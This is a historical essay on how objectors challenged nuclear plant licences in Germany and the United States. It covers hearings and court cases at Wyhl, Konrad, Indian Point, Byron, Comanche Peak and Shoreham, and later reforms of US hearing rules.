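In a normal German licence application, objectors were not provided with paid scientists, and no premier attended. Danzmann explains in *The Challenge of Public Hearings as Experienced in the FRG* that once the applicant's file is complete, the licensing authority announces the project in its official gazette and a local newspaper. People then have two months to submit written objections before the objection hearing.

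Someone with Klaus Traube's knowledge of reactors could ask the company's engineers an awkward question at the hearing, but could not make them answer it. The authority then decides whether to grant the licence. It must refuse if the applicant has not taken the precautions that current science and technology require, and it has some discretion to refuse even if the applicant has. People whose rights the licence may infringe can then challenge it in the administrative courts. A lawsuit normally suspends the licence, but the authority can allow work to start anyway.

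The dispute at Wyhl, a wine-growing village on the Rhine, showed how little an objection hearing could do to settle a conflict. About 90,000 people objected to a nuclear power station there, and many who attended the July 1974 hearing walked out in protest at how officials ran it. The state of Baden-Württemberg licensed the first stage of construction in January 1975. Protesters occupied the site in February and stayed for most of the year.

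The objectors at first did better in court. In 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg cancelled the licence because the design had no concrete shell to contain a burst pressure vessel, the danger that Sir Alan Cottrell had raised in Britain. A higher court reversed this in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the reversal in 1985. It held that the licensing authority was responsible for assessing risks. A court could check whether the authority had investigated thoroughly and made cautious enough assumptions, but could not replace the authority's judgement with its own. This made it much harder for later challengers to win on a disputed technical question. But the state's premier had already said in 1983 that the region did not need the plant for the next ten years, and the company never built it.

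**Wackersdorf**, in Bavaria, became the site for the reprocessing plant that Albrecht had turned down. Construction began in 1985 amid fierce protests, which grew after Chernobyl. When the authority published a new safety report in 1988, it received about 880,000 objections by the usual count, many of them from Austria. Many people had signed lists or printed forms. By law, the authority has to answer each argument rather than each signature, so it grouped the objections by subject for a hearing that lasted several weeks.

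The electricity companies gave up the plant in 1989, though the licensing authority had never refused it. Breloer and Breyer attribute this to the protests and to fading political support, which raised the cost and risk of continuing. But reprocessing in France was also considerably cheaper, and the companies had just arranged to use it.

**Konrad**, a disused iron mine in Lower Saxony, is the case where objectors had the most time to speak and still lost. The federal government applied in 1982 to bury low- and intermediate-level waste there. By 1991 the state government opposed the project and was slow to publish the file, so the federal environment minister ordered it to. Nearly 290,000 people objected. The hearing took 75 days between September 1992 and March 1993, almost as long as the Windscale inquiry.

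The state approved the repository in 2002 but limited it to 303,000 cubic metres of waste instead of the 650,000 in the application, mainly because waste forecasts had fallen. A court in Lüneburg dismissed lawsuits by the city of Salzgitter, two neighbouring municipalities and a farming family in 2006. The approval became final the next year, but the repository has still not opened.

### Arguments that came too late

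Anyone planning to sue had a strong reason to take part in this procedure, even if they expected little from the hearing. Under a rule German lawyers call preclusion, the authority could ignore any point an objector had not raised within the two months, and for a long time the courts had to ignore it as well.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 1982 in a case about Wyhl brought by the nearby municipality of Sasbach. A good argument for the rule is that an authority can correct a mistake fairly cheaply before it issues a licence, and without a deadline an opponent could keep quiet about a flaw until the company had spent a great deal of money. The courts also required objectors only to outline which of their interests was in danger and why, not to produce a scientific paper.

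Still, the rule was hard on people without experts. Neighbours had two months to find possible faults in a file the applicant had spent several years preparing. If they objected only to noise and traffic, and an engineer later pointed out a weakness in the cooling system, they could not raise it in court.

The European Commission took Germany to the EU Court of Justice over this and several other restrictions on environmental lawsuits. In October 2015, in case C-137/14, the court ruled that Germany could not limit a lawsuit to objections raised during the administrative procedure. EU law on environmental impact assessment and industrial emissions gives the public a right to challenge whether a decision is lawful, and the judges found nothing in it that allowed this condition. Germany had argued that the rule made procedures more efficient and gave companies certainty. The court was not persuaded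 that a full review would undermine either aim, but it said that a country could still exclude arguments held back abusively or in bad faith.

Since Germany changed its law in 2017, courts reviewing projects that need an environmental impact assessment, including new nuclear plants, can consider points that nobody raised in time at the administrative stage. The two-month deadline still applies to the objection hearing, and people who sue have ten weeks to set out their reasons.

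## Arguing over risk estimates: the Indian Point hearings, 1981 to 1983

Unlike German objectors, American intervenors could cross-examine a company's experts. At the hearings on the Indian Point nuclear plant, on the Hudson River about 25 miles north of New York City, they questioned the company's experts about a probabilistic risk assessment, an estimate of how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. Units 2 and 3 already had licences and were running, so the dispute was about whether to shut them down.

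### How the case began

In September 1979, six months after the Three Mile Island accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) petitioned the NRC to shut down Units 2 and 3 at Indian Point and decommission Unit 1, which had not run since 1974. Consolidated Edison (Con Edison) owned Unit 2, and the Power Authority of the State of New York, a public body, owned Unit 3. In February 1980 the NRC's director of reactor regulation refused to close the two reactors but ordered extra safety measures. According to *Indian Point Special Proceeding* (Plaine, 1983), the commissioners neither upheld nor overturned his decision. They instead announced a hearing, which the law did not require.

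The commissioners also asked a task force whether the reactors could run in the meantime. It reported that the large population nearby made the site much riskier than average, but that the reactors' design reduced the risk by about the same factor. The task force was much less certain about the design than about the site, because it is easier to count people than to predict accidents. The commissioners let the reactors run. The owners argued that the report made a hearing unnecessary, but the commissioners disagreed because the task force had worked quickly and had not disclosed its detailed methods and data.

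The commissioners were divided over what to ask. Bickwit (1980), in *Redraft of Indian Point Order*, set out the two proposals. Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford wanted to know how likely experts thought a core melt was, and then what would follow if one happened at Indian Point and the containment failed. John Ahearne and Joseph Hendrie preferred to ask about overall risk, safety improvements and emergency plans. Their questions survived almost unchanged in January 1981, when the commissioners told an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board to investigate:

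1. the risk from serious accidents, including ones worse than the plants were designed to withstand
2. how much the measures of February 1980 improved safety
3. the state of emergency planning
4. what improvements in that planning were feasible
5. how the risks compared with those of other licensed plants
6. what a shutdown would mean for energy, the economy and the environment
7. whether the governor of New York wanted to take an official position

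The fifth question mattered most, because the commissioners planned to base their decision mainly on how extreme Indian Point's risks were compared with those of other plants. Intervenors could prove that an accident would be catastrophic and still lose if other reactors were about as dangerous. The board could not examine those reactors in detail.

The parties had full rights to discovery and cross-examination. No side had the burden of persuasion, so if the evidence was evenly balanced, the board was to report that. The board could only make recommendations, and the commissioners remained free to get information from any source. They asked for an answer within a year, but the answer took almost three.

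### How a risk estimate adds up

To estimate the risk from a reactor, analysts multiply the frequency of each type of accident by the harm it would do, then add up the results. The round numbers below illustrate the method and are not estimates for Indian Point:

| Accident | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts, containment holds | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
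| Core melts, containment fails hours later | 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 0.002 |
| Core melts, radioactive material escapes at once | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.0121 |

The rarest accident accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. If ten times as many people lived around the reactor, the total would rise to about 0.121. A design that made every accident ten times less likely would bring it back to 0.0121, and the task force argued that Indian Point's design offset its large nearby population in this way. If evacuation cut the deaths in the worst accident from 10,000 to 4,000, the total would fall by about half, so an assumption about buses and traffic can affect the total as much as a change to the reactor.

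The frequencies are the hardest part to estimate, because too few core melts have happened to measure them directly. Analysts instead calculate them from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. Suppose the grid fails once in ten years, and each of three backup generators fails to start once in a hundred attempts. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 in 10 million chance per year of losing all power. But a single flood or maintenance mistake could disable all three generators, so the real chance could be far higher.

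The NRC had published the first large study of this kind in 1975. Three years later, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The commissioners acknowledged this problem in their 1981 order but thought comparing plants would partly avoid it. They were right about errors that affect every plant equally, such as a wrong estimate of how many cancers a dose of radiation causes. But the argument for Indian Point depended on it having better equipment than other plants, and errors about that equipment do not cancel out.

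### The owners' study and its critics

The owners hired consultants to prepare the *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study*, published in 1982. Dennis Bley, one of its principal investigators, later testified for the owners on how Indian Point compared with other plants.

The study covered fires, storms and earthquakes as well as equipment failures, and this led to some useful changes. An earthquake could have damaged Unit 2's control room because a building of the closed Unit 1 stood so close to it. Moore (1984) recounted in *NRC Staff Response to the Commission's Order of July 30, 1984* that the owners put padding between the two buildings. They also changed Unit 2's operating rules so that it would shut down before a threatening hurricane arrived, and modified both operating units to reduce the danger from fire. The study and a review that Sandia National Laboratories did for the NRC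 had identified the hurricane and fire problems.

Moore, a lawyer for the NRC's staff, also summarised the staff's reasons for thinking the design was better than average. In one of the worst accidents, a pipe connected to the reactor bursts outside the containment, so radioactive material can escape directly. Each Indian Point unit had one such pipe, while other plants had three to six. Each unit also had three diesel generators, and the site had three gas turbines, giving it more backup power than any other plant. But about ten times as many people lived around Indian Point as around an average reactor. The staff concluded that the risk to an individual neighbour was probably average or well below average, while the risk to the population as a whole was probably average or above.

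This comparison was incomplete because there were too few studies of earthquakes, fires and storms at other plants. The staff therefore compared Indian Point's severe releases from all causes, after the repairs, with other plants' releases from internal failures alone, and found Indian Point roughly average. This was cautious, since it counted more dangers against Indian Point than against the others, but the full range of risks that the commissioners wanted to use as their standard remained unknown.

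The intervenors, who included UCS, the New York Public Interest Research Group and several local groups, had no comparable study and concentrated on the consequences of an accident. Jan Beyea, the physicist who had calculated large releases for the Gorleben review, testified with a colleague about the effects a large release could have at Indian Point. The intervenors argued that in some weather life-threatening doses could reach New York City, which had no suitable emergency plan. They also argued that contamination in the Hudson could affect beaches as far away as Coney Island.

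The judges of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board asked some of the most searching questions about the study. In August 1982 Sandia's reviewers reported that the study did not cover pressurised thermal shock, in which cold water suddenly cools a reactor vessel that is still under pressure and may crack steel that radiation has made brittle. No other risk study had covered it, and Sandia had not had time to evaluate it. The board ordered the staff and owners to address the danger, and asked whether the record of near-accidents at American reactors from 1969 to 1979 cast doubt on the study's frequency estimates.

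### The commissioners narrow the case

In April 1982 the board admitted a broad set of contentions. On 27 July, with the hearing under way, the commissioners told the board to review them again and remove any that would not help answer the commissioners' questions. Participants who described the consequences of an accident now also had to discuss its probability. To argue for an additional safety device, they first had to submit enough written material for the board to find that a significant risk remained and that the device would significantly reduce it.

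The first condition was reasonable, since a description of a disaster is little help in deciding whether to close a plant if nobody knows how likely the disaster is. The second was close to circular, because the hearing was supposed to find out whether the risk was significant. The board softened the second condition by asking only for an adequate showing that such a risk might exist. It also used recent NRC reports to support some of the intervenors' contentions, even when the intervenors had not cited them.

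On 1 September the Power Authority argued that every group had to provide its own witnesses on both probability and consequences. Later that month the commissioners explained that a witness did not have to cover both. A group could take its probabilities from the owners or the NRC's staff, but it would then be relying partly on the study it was criticising. The board then rejected the Power Authority's argument, saying it rested on a "frivolous assertion" about how the groups had been working together.

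The board's chairman, Louis Carter, resigned on 1 September, five weeks after the commissioners issued their instructions, according to the NRC's *Order* (1982). Two days later, a local legislator wrote in *Response of County Legislator Richard Brodsky* (1982) that the instructions and the correspondence that followed raised doubts about whether the case could achieve its "supposed purposes". James Gleason replaced Carter, and the two technical judges, Oscar Paris and Frederick Shon, stayed on.

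In October the board issued its revised contentions. The main one had previously listed many kinds of harm, including genetic effects and contamination of farmland and wildlife areas. The new version covered only health and property, but it still included New York City.

### The evacuation plans

The dispute over emergency planning came closer than the argument about risk to shutting down the reactors. In the summer of 1982 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found significant deficiencies in the plans, which started a 120-day period for correcting them. If the deficiencies remained after that, the NRC had to consider a shutdown. Rockland County, across the river from the plant, had left the joint plan to write its own. In Westchester County, officials were not sure enough bus drivers would turn up for an evacuation.

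On 5 May 1983 the commissioners warned that they would close both reactors on 9 June unless the plans improved. Con Edison (1983) submitted its answer two weeks later. State officials agreed to stand in for Rockland County, and in June the commissioners let the reactors stay open. Challengers had much more leverage over the plans than over a risk estimate that was near the average and had a wide margin of error, because the NRC's rules set standards that a plan could clearly fail.

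### What the board recommended

On 24 October 1983 all three judges concluded that the reactors could keep running with reasonable assurance of safety. They decided against requiring a filtered vent, which would relieve pressure in the containment while trapping most of the radioactive material, or a separate containment into which excess pressure could escape. They recommended a monitor for loose parts inside Unit 3, standard limits on radioactive iodine at Unit 2 and a safety assurance programme at both. They also wanted the staff to investigate whether Unit 2's operator should take precautions when forecasters warned of tornadoes.

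The judges disagreed about how to interpret the risk estimates. Paris and Shon, the majority, thought that adding up expected deaths could hide what mattered most. In the example above, the worst accident adds 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that kills one person every century. Most people would not regard these two risks as equal. Paris and Shon therefore asked the commissioners to consider rare but very severe accidents separately, and suggested that they might permit less risk as the possible consequences grew.

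Gleason dissented, objecting that this would single out Indian Point and a few other sites when the staff had found no reason to think its risks were far outside the normal range. The majority replied that they were warning against reading the totals uncritically and did not want anyone to ignore the low probabilities.

The NRC's staff sided with Gleason. Besides totals, they had presented curves showing the chance that an accident would kill more than any given number of people. In the example above, such a curve would show a yearly chance of 1 in 1 million for 10,000 deaths and about 1 in 90,000 for at least 200. The staff argued that these curves already took severe accidents into account. But how much worse it is for 10,000 people to die at once than separately is a value judgement, which a curve of probabilities cannot settle, and the majority were right to leave it to the commissioners.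 Gleason's complaint about fairness was a good argument for applying the same rule to every reactor near a large city. In 1980, the commissioners had promised a separate proceeding on such reactors.

### The decision of 1985

The commissioners' own staff, who were a party to the case and opposed further safety devices, helped them interpret the evidence. At a 1984 briefing, the staff explained the risk assessment and its uncertainties to them. The other parties could comment in writing on the staff's September presentation, and the owners wrote that they agreed with it.

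The commissioners decided on 7 May 1985 to let both reactors keep running. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1985) records that they asked the staff to study whether high winds or flying debris could damage important buildings at Unit 2, to keep following research on filtered vents, and to report within 60 days on the remaining problems in the emergency plans. They also told the staff to cancel the safety measures of February 1980 unless other rules required them.

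Darrell Eisenhut, a senior NRC official, carried out this last instruction for Unit 2 in July. The owner had already completed 18 of the 39 items and could not undo them, 13 lapsed, and general NRC requirements covered the other eight. The board had found a small benefit from the measures that nobody could quantify, and the commissioners decided that the reduction in risk was not "substantial". After a hearing lasting several years, UCS had lost some of the measures its petition had produced.

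### Challenging someone else's model

The best evidence for letting the owners prepare the risk study is that they found faults in their own plant and fixed them before the board reported. They had the drawings, maintenance records and money needed for the work. But they also decided what to include, and cross-examination can test a number in a report much more easily than it can uncover an accident nobody has modelled.

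Outsiders could test a risk study without necessarily producing a complete one of their own. They could look for accidents it had left out, compare its predictions with operating experience, or change an important assumption to see how much the result changed. Sandia's review was useful because its specialists worked independently of the owners, although lack of time limited them too. Intervenors with similar access and expertise might have found more, but they would still have faced commissioners who chose to judge Indian Point mainly against other plants.

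New York State had more success with a narrower challenge when Indian Point's licences came up for renewal. It disputed the assumptions about the time and cost of cleaning up after an accident. A licensing board ruled against the state, but the commissioners overturned that ruling in May 2016 and ordered further calculations. Lyman (2016), in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*, thought the commissioners' decision might improve how the agency estimates the effects of accidents. Lyman worked for UCS, which had started the earlier case. New York could pay for lawyers and experts over several years, and it only had to show that particular inputs needed another look.

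The reactors closed for other reasons. In January 2017 Entergy, by then the owner of both, agreed with the state and the environmental group Riverkeeper to shut them down. Cheap natural gas had lowered the price of electricity, and the agreement also ended long disputes over the licences and the plant's use of river water. Unit 2 shut down in April 2020 and Unit 3 a year later. The NRC refused requests for a hearing on the plant's sale to Holtec, which was to dismantle it. In March 2021 the agency's chairman told Senator Chuck Schumer that he could not reverse that decision on his own, according to ExchangeMonitor's *No Hearings for Indian Point Sale, NRC Chair Tells Schumer* (2021).

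## What challengers could win: Byron's refused licence and the Comanche Peak settlement

Other American challengers achieved much more than the Union of Concerned Scientists did at Indian Point, though seldom through a board's final ruling. A challenge could end in six ways, and several could apply to the same plant:

| Result | How it came about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A board found that the applicant had not proved its case | Byron, Illinois, in 1984 |
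| Licence conditions | A board let the plant run but required something extra | Three Mile Island 1, which restarted in 1985 under conditions on training and equipment |
| Redesign | The company changed the plant to satisfy a board | Comanche Peak, Texas, from 1984 |
| Delay | Hearings or repairs postponed the start | Comanche Peak, ten years late |
| Settlement | Challengers withdrew in return for concessions | Palisades, Michigan, where the owner agreed to cooling towers in 1971 |
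| Abandonment | The company gave up because of costs, falling demand or politics | Black Fox, Oklahoma, in 1982 |

Delay usually gave challengers their strongest leverage, because a company that had borrowed billions of dollars had to pay interest on a plant that earned nothing. This leverage was crude, since delay cost the company just as much when the challengers were wrong.

### Byron

On 13 January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for Byron, a two-reactor plant about 17 miles southwest of Rockford, Illinois. The applicant, Commonwealth Edison, had nearly finished the first reactor. Challengers including the Rockford League of Women Voters had disputed eight issues at hearings the previous year. The board decided seven in the company's favour, according to a later proposed decision in the case, but found that the company had not met its burden of proof on quality assurance.

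Quality assurance is the system of inspections and records that shows whether contractors have built a plant as designed. The board had particular doubts about Hatfield Electric, which installed much of the wiring. If a contractor's inspectors are badly trained, their sign-offs are weak evidence that the work was done properly, and much of the work they approved is hard to reach once the plant is almost complete.

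Commonwealth Edison was already rechecking samples of the inspectors' work, but the board would not grant a licence first and leave the NRC's staff to review the results later. The company appealed, and the NRC's appeal board sent the case back for another hearing, where challengers could question witnesses about the rechecking programme and the inspectors' training. In October the licensing board accepted the new evidence and authorised a licence. Byron began commercial operation in 1985 and is still running.

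The refusal lasted nine months and helped mainly by making the company defend the results under oath before the plant started. The board had refused the licence for lack of proof, and a company with enough money can usually overcome that kind of refusal by producing more.

### Pipe supports at Comanche Peak

Juanita Ellis, a former church secretary, and five others founded the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE) in Dallas in January 1974. They opposed plans by the company later called TU Electric to build two reactors at Comanche Peak, about 75 miles away. Texas Monthly's *Power Switch* recounts that the state police kept a file on one of the founders, an airline pilot, and labelled him a subversive. The scandal that followed helped persuade Ellis that officials and the company needed closer watching.

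CASE and two other groups requested a hearing on the operating licence, and in 1980 the board admitted 25 contentions. By March 1982 the other two groups had dropped out, leaving CASE to continue without a lawyer and with very little money. Before the hearings that June, CASE received some 30,000 pages through discovery in 45 days, a figure it gave the board when ordered to cut down its exhibits (CASE, 1982). Ellis's husband wheeled boxes of documents into the hearing room, and she sometimes found papers that the company's lawyers could not.

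The most damaging evidence came from two engineers who had worked at the plant, Mark Walsh and Jack Doyle. Walsh quit in 1982 after failing to convince his bosses that some pipe supports were defective. These metal braces hold up pipes, including those that carry cooling water, and a pipe that breaks loose could cut off the water to the reactor. Doyle supplied stacks of design documents. According to Texas Monthly, some supports could rotate or slide along the pipe, and in other cases the pipe was holding up the support. Other witnesses described supports that workers had left out or installed the wrong way round.

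The company replied that its engineers revised the designs in stages and would catch mistakes in a final check. In December 1983 the board, chaired by Peter Bloch, ruled that this did not satisfy NRC rules requiring the company to find and correct faults promptly. The board found that the evidence cast doubt on the quality of the plant's design as a whole, though it did not find that the supports would fail. It ruled that the company would have to remove that doubt before it could have a licence. This meant that the challengers, two engineers and a volunteer, did not have to recalculate thousands of supports, which they could not have done themselves.

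CASE also had evidence from construction workers and quality inspectors. Many said managers had harassed or intimidated inspectors who reported faults, and the board held separate hearings on these complaints in 1984. When a company lawyer attacked a young inspector's testimony, Ellis broke down in tears and could not continue. That night she called Billie Garde of the Government Accountability Project, a group that represented whistleblowers, and from then on CASE had experienced lawyers.

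### Rebuilding the plant

TU Electric started a large reinspection programme in 1984, and its teams found more problems than the challengers had found. In January 1985 the company asked the board to suspend the hearings. Over the next four years it redid thousands of drawings and calculations, replaced four senior executives and brought in a new engineering firm. According to Texas Monthly, the plant had more safety modifications than any other in the country.

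CASE argued that the firms checking the plant were not independent. Its filing quoted one contract that required the contractor to help complete the steps needed "to achieve full power licensing". That does not prove that the contractor hid anything, but a firm with that job was an odd choice to judge whether the plant deserved a licence.

In 1986 CASE gained a second hearing because the company had let the construction permit for Unit 1 expire and needed an extension. CASE also sued to stop construction in the meantime but lost in June 1987, when an appeals court held that a hearing on the extension could cover only whether the company had good cause for it, according to ELR's *Citizens Ass'n for Sound Energy v. NRC* (1987).

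TU had expected to finish the plant by 1980 for $779 million. The first reactor started in April 1990, and the total cost passed $11 billion. Inflation, interest and new rules after Three Mile Island caused part of the increase, so the challengers can't be blamed for all of it. Much of the rest went on correcting the company's avoidable mistakes.

The best evidence for CASE's influence on the design is a letter from William Counsil, who took charge of the company's nuclear operations in 1985. The Texas Observer (1989) quotes him crediting CASE with revealing design faults that nobody else, including his own company, "had fully recognized or discovered". Counsil was making a settlement offer, so he had a reason to praise CASE. But the admission was also awkward for the company, which would soon have to convince state regulators that it had managed the project well.

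### The settlement

Counsil called Ellis in June 1986, and they met for three hours at a restaurant in Dallas. He later gave her boxes of company papers from the boot of his car. That November he asked what it would take to settle. They kept the talks secret, and Ellis kept taking workers' statements and raising money to fight the licence. Texas Monthly estimated that each year of delay was costing the company about $1 billion.

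CASE and TU signed an agreement on 28 June 1988. They signed a second document with the NRC's staff two days later, and on 13 July the board dismissed the case. The main terms were:

- TU paid CASE $4.5 million towards almost a decade of expenses, as Jeff Posey reported in D Magazine.
- TU also paid about $5.5 million to settle workers' claims. Senate staff said that 11 workers shared this money, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Senate Panel to Study Comanche Peak Pacts* (1989), though other accounts put the number at about 50.
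- Ellis and Garde joined the Operations Review Committee, a nine-member body that oversaw safety at the plant. The Texas Observer's *Critical Compromise* (1989) gives the term as five years or until one year after the second reactor began commercial operation.
- TU paid for CASE's continuing expenses and technical help, and had to tell the group about changes to the plant and the results of inspections.

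The agreement and its exhibits were 81 pages long, according to a list in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1989). The list also includes an NRC procedure from September 1988 for settling disputes under the agreement.

American challengers had settled before, as at Palisades. But The Nation, a left-wing magazine, had reason to call this agreement unprecedented, because the company paid its main opponent several million dollars and gave her a role in overseeing the plant.

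### What CASE did with its access

The settlement let CASE's consultants work inside the plant, which few intervenors could do. Their longest dispute was about scaling calculations, which convert a physical measurement, such as pressure, into the electrical signal an instrument sends. If the conversion is wrong, a safety system may switch on too late.

A worker had raised the problem in November 1987. After the settlement, CASE hired a consultant to help him, and both took part in a special company audit. CASE (1993) describes the report that followed in 1990, which had 445 pages and 1,742 pages of attachments. The company and the NRC's staff both thought CASE had exaggerated the danger, but the company corrected its programme, and NRC inspectors praised the result in 1991. A licensing board would probably not have spent three years on such a technical point, especially one that Ellis herself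 struggled to explain to a reporter.

The group could no longer stop the plant, however. When TU applied for a full-power licence for Unit 1 in April 1990, Ellis asked the NRC to wait because she still could not say that the plant was safe. The NRC issued the licence on 17 April. Two years earlier, the company would have had to answer her objections before a board, but it had since paid to settle the case, and she now had two seats on a committee of nine.

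### Whether CASE sold the hearing

The Nation's *The Co-opting of CASE* (1989) complained that the group most responsible for uncovering problems at the plant had put it on a fast track to operation. The settlement left a gap in the public record, because the case was dismissed before the board ruled on quality assurance, the only contention in the original case still unresolved. The NRC's staff judged the repairs instead, and no outsider cross-examined the people who had made them.

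Other groups could not take over the case. Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation (CFUR), which had split from CASE in the 1970s and left the hearing in 1982, applied to return in August 1988. The commissioners refused that December. They explained in a 1989 order that a party that relies on another to represent its interests takes the risk that the other party will stop. CFUR later lost in court.

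That is a normal rule in lawsuits, but here it meant that a group could protect itself against someone else's settlement only by staying in the case for years and paying for its own lawyers. Volunteers could seldom afford that, and the hearing would have been longer if several groups had tried. The NRC could have let another group take over the remaining contention without starting again.

Some people also accused TU of paying workers to keep quiet. The NRC's staff read the releases that workers had signed in the 1988 settlements and reported in January 1990 that none barred them from going to the agency. Many of these workers had already testified before the board. A Senate subcommittee looked into the payments in 1989, and its chairman, John Breaux, was satisfied with CASE's agreement. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and a later NRC investigation did not substantiate the accusation.

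The evidence therefore does not support the claim that TU bought silence through the CASE agreement. Workers could still talk to an NRC inspector, but they could no longer give sworn evidence to a board that could keep the plant shut.

CASE's decision was still reasonable. After so much rebuilding, the company would probably have won its licence eventually, as Commonwealth Edison had at Byron, and CASE would then have had no money and no access. By settling, it gave up a threat that was losing value and got five years of access to the plant. The critics' complaint about the secrecy is stronger. Ellis's supporters and the plant's other opponents did not know she was negotiating, so they had no chance to object or to prepare to continue without her.

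### Joseph Macktal and the ban on gagging clauses

One earlier settlement at Comanche Peak did restrict what a worker could say. Joseph Macktal, an electrical foreman for the plant's builder, Brown & Root, had raised safety concerns and filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department under the law that protects nuclear workers. In January 1987 Brown & Root agreed to pay $35,000 to him and his lawyers. In return, he could not testify voluntarily about the plant's safety in any proceeding and had to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena.

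Macktal changed his mind, asked the Labor Secretary to reject the deal, and made it public. The NRC was slow to see the problem. When the commissioners refused CFUR's petition in December 1988, they remarked that they saw nothing illegal in the agreement, because it did not stop Macktal from speaking to the NRC's staff. Macktal objected, and in April 1989 they withdrew the remark but refused to let him join the case. They also told him it was "regrettable" that he had held back information from the staff in 1986.

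By the end of that month the NRC was telling nuclear companies that such agreements were "not acceptable", Cass Peterson reported in the Washington Post article *Nuclear Workers' Silence Probed* (1989). It ordered them to disclose by 31 July any agreements that restricted employees from raising safety issues with the agency. By then Senate investigators had found a second such deal, between another worker and a contractor at the same plant. A company spokesman said that the restrictions in Macktal's agreement were very narrow and doubted that his real concern was safety. But his motive hardly affected whether a builder should be able to pay a witness to avoid a hearing.

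In 1990 the NRC changed its rules to ban these clauses. Under the current version in the eCFR, the official online collection of federal regulations, no agreement about a person's employment may prohibit, restrict or discourage them from reporting safety problems. This includes agreements that settle a retaliation complaint.

Macktal's own case took longer. The Labor Secretary at first removed the offending clause and approved the rest, but an appeals court ruled in 1991 that the Secretary could only accept or reject a settlement as a whole. In October 1993 a new Secretary, Robert Reich, rejected it. Reich noted in his decision, *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), that the NRC's instructions to companies might not protect a worker who contacted a different agency. He also worried that approving any part of the agreement would encourage employers to try similar language, according to Prevention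 of Corporate Liability's *Labor Secretary Rejects Settlement Requiring Whistleblowers to Keep Mum* (1993). Macktal could then pursue his retaliation claim, which he lost in 1999.

### Shoreham

At Shoreham on Long Island, the challengers included a county government that could refuse to help with emergency planning, a power that CASE lacked. After the Three Mile Island accident, a plant could not get a full-power licence without a workable emergency plan, which normally depended on local police and officials. In February 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could get people off the narrow, crowded island safely, and it refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic, but New York courts ruled that they had no legal authority to do so. In 1987 the NRC made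 it easier for a company to qualify without local governments' help, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power licence. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity rates. Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and never ran above 5 per cent of its power, although no board had found the reactor itself unsafe.

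## How US hearing rules were tightened, 1981 to 2026

The owners of plants like Shoreham blamed the hearings for their troubles, arguing that intervenors had little chance of winning on the evidence but could make a company pay interest on an idle plant for years. The NRC largely accepted that its hearings were too slow and tightened them in 1981, 1989, 2004 and 2026.

### How much of the delay came from intervenors

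American reactors certainly took longer to license as time went on. These plants are examples, not averages:

| Plant | Application | Construction permit | Months to permit | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden 2, Illinois | April 1965 | January 1966 | 9 | 1970 |
| Indian Point 2, New York | December 1965 | October 1966 | 10 | 1974 |
| Calvert Cliffs 1, Maryland | January 1968 | July 1969 | 18 | 1975 |
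| Shoreham, New York | May 1968 | April 1973 | 59 | Never |
| McGuire 1, North Carolina | September 1970 | February 1973 | 29 | 1981 |
| Limerick 1, Pennsylvania | February 1970 | June 1974 | 52 | 1986 |

Limerick's permit took about three and a half years longer than Dresden's. But Limerick also took about seven years longer to build, and intervenors had much less influence over construction.

Several other things delayed reactors. Companies ordered larger models before anyone had much experience of running the smaller ones, so the AEC's staff had more questions and kept adding requirements. After the Browns Ferry fire and the Three Mile Island accident, owners had to change plants that were already half built. High interest rates and weaker growth in demand gave owners reasons to build slowly. Limerick's owner, for example, slowed construction in the 1970s because it had trouble raising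 money. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), traced the industry's problems to slower demand, high costs, uneven management, changing regulation and public opposition.

It is hard to say how much of the blame for delay intervenors deserve, because their biggest single contribution to it came from a court case they won. In 1971 a citizens' group that opposed the Calvert Cliffs plant persuaded a federal appeals court that the AEC was not obeying the new law on environmental reviews. The AEC rewrote its procedures, and licensing became very slow for more than a year. An industry lawyer could blame the intervenors for that delay, while an environmental lawyer could blame the AEC.

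Shoreham's construction permit is a similarly ambiguous case. Local opponents fought it through about 70 days of hearings, but during the same period the owner decided to build a much bigger reactor than it had applied for.

A dispute does cause delay when the plant is complete and nothing else is unresolved. The industry's best example is Seabrook in New Hampshire. Its owners finished the first reactor in 1986 but didn't get a full-power licence until March 1990, largely because Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation. The main owner went bankrupt in the meantime.

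More recent experience suggests the opposite. The company behind two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia applied for its licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The licensing board had resolved the last contested safety issue in 2010, well before the NRC approved the final reactor design. The reactors opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, because of construction problems.

### Timetables and sanctions, 1981

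In May 1981 the commissioners issued a policy statement on how licensing boards should run their cases. They warned that, for the first time, companies might finish several plants before the hearings on them ended, which could cost billions of dollars. The NRC had concentrated on operating plants for more than a year and a half after Three Mile Island, and its reviews of new plants had fallen behind while companies kept building. The commissioners didn't blame the intervenors for the delay.

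The statement mostly told boards to use powers they already had. It said they should set and enforce timetables, make intervenors with similar interests present a joint case, encourage settlements, and decide a point without a hearing if the parties had no real dispute about the facts. If a party ignored its obligations, the board could refuse its filings, stop it from cross-examining, dismiss its contentions or, in severe cases, remove it from the proceeding.

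Intervenors could fairly complain that the commissioners were rushing them because of a backlog the agency had caused. The companies' predicted completion dates were also unreliable. Comanche Peak's owners, for example, expected to finish the plant in the early 1980s, but it needed years of rebuilding. Still, the statement left the intervenors' rights intact, and a badly run hearing was expensive for them too.

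Congress went further in January 1983 by letting the NRC issue temporary operating licences before a hearing ended. That power expired at the end of the year.

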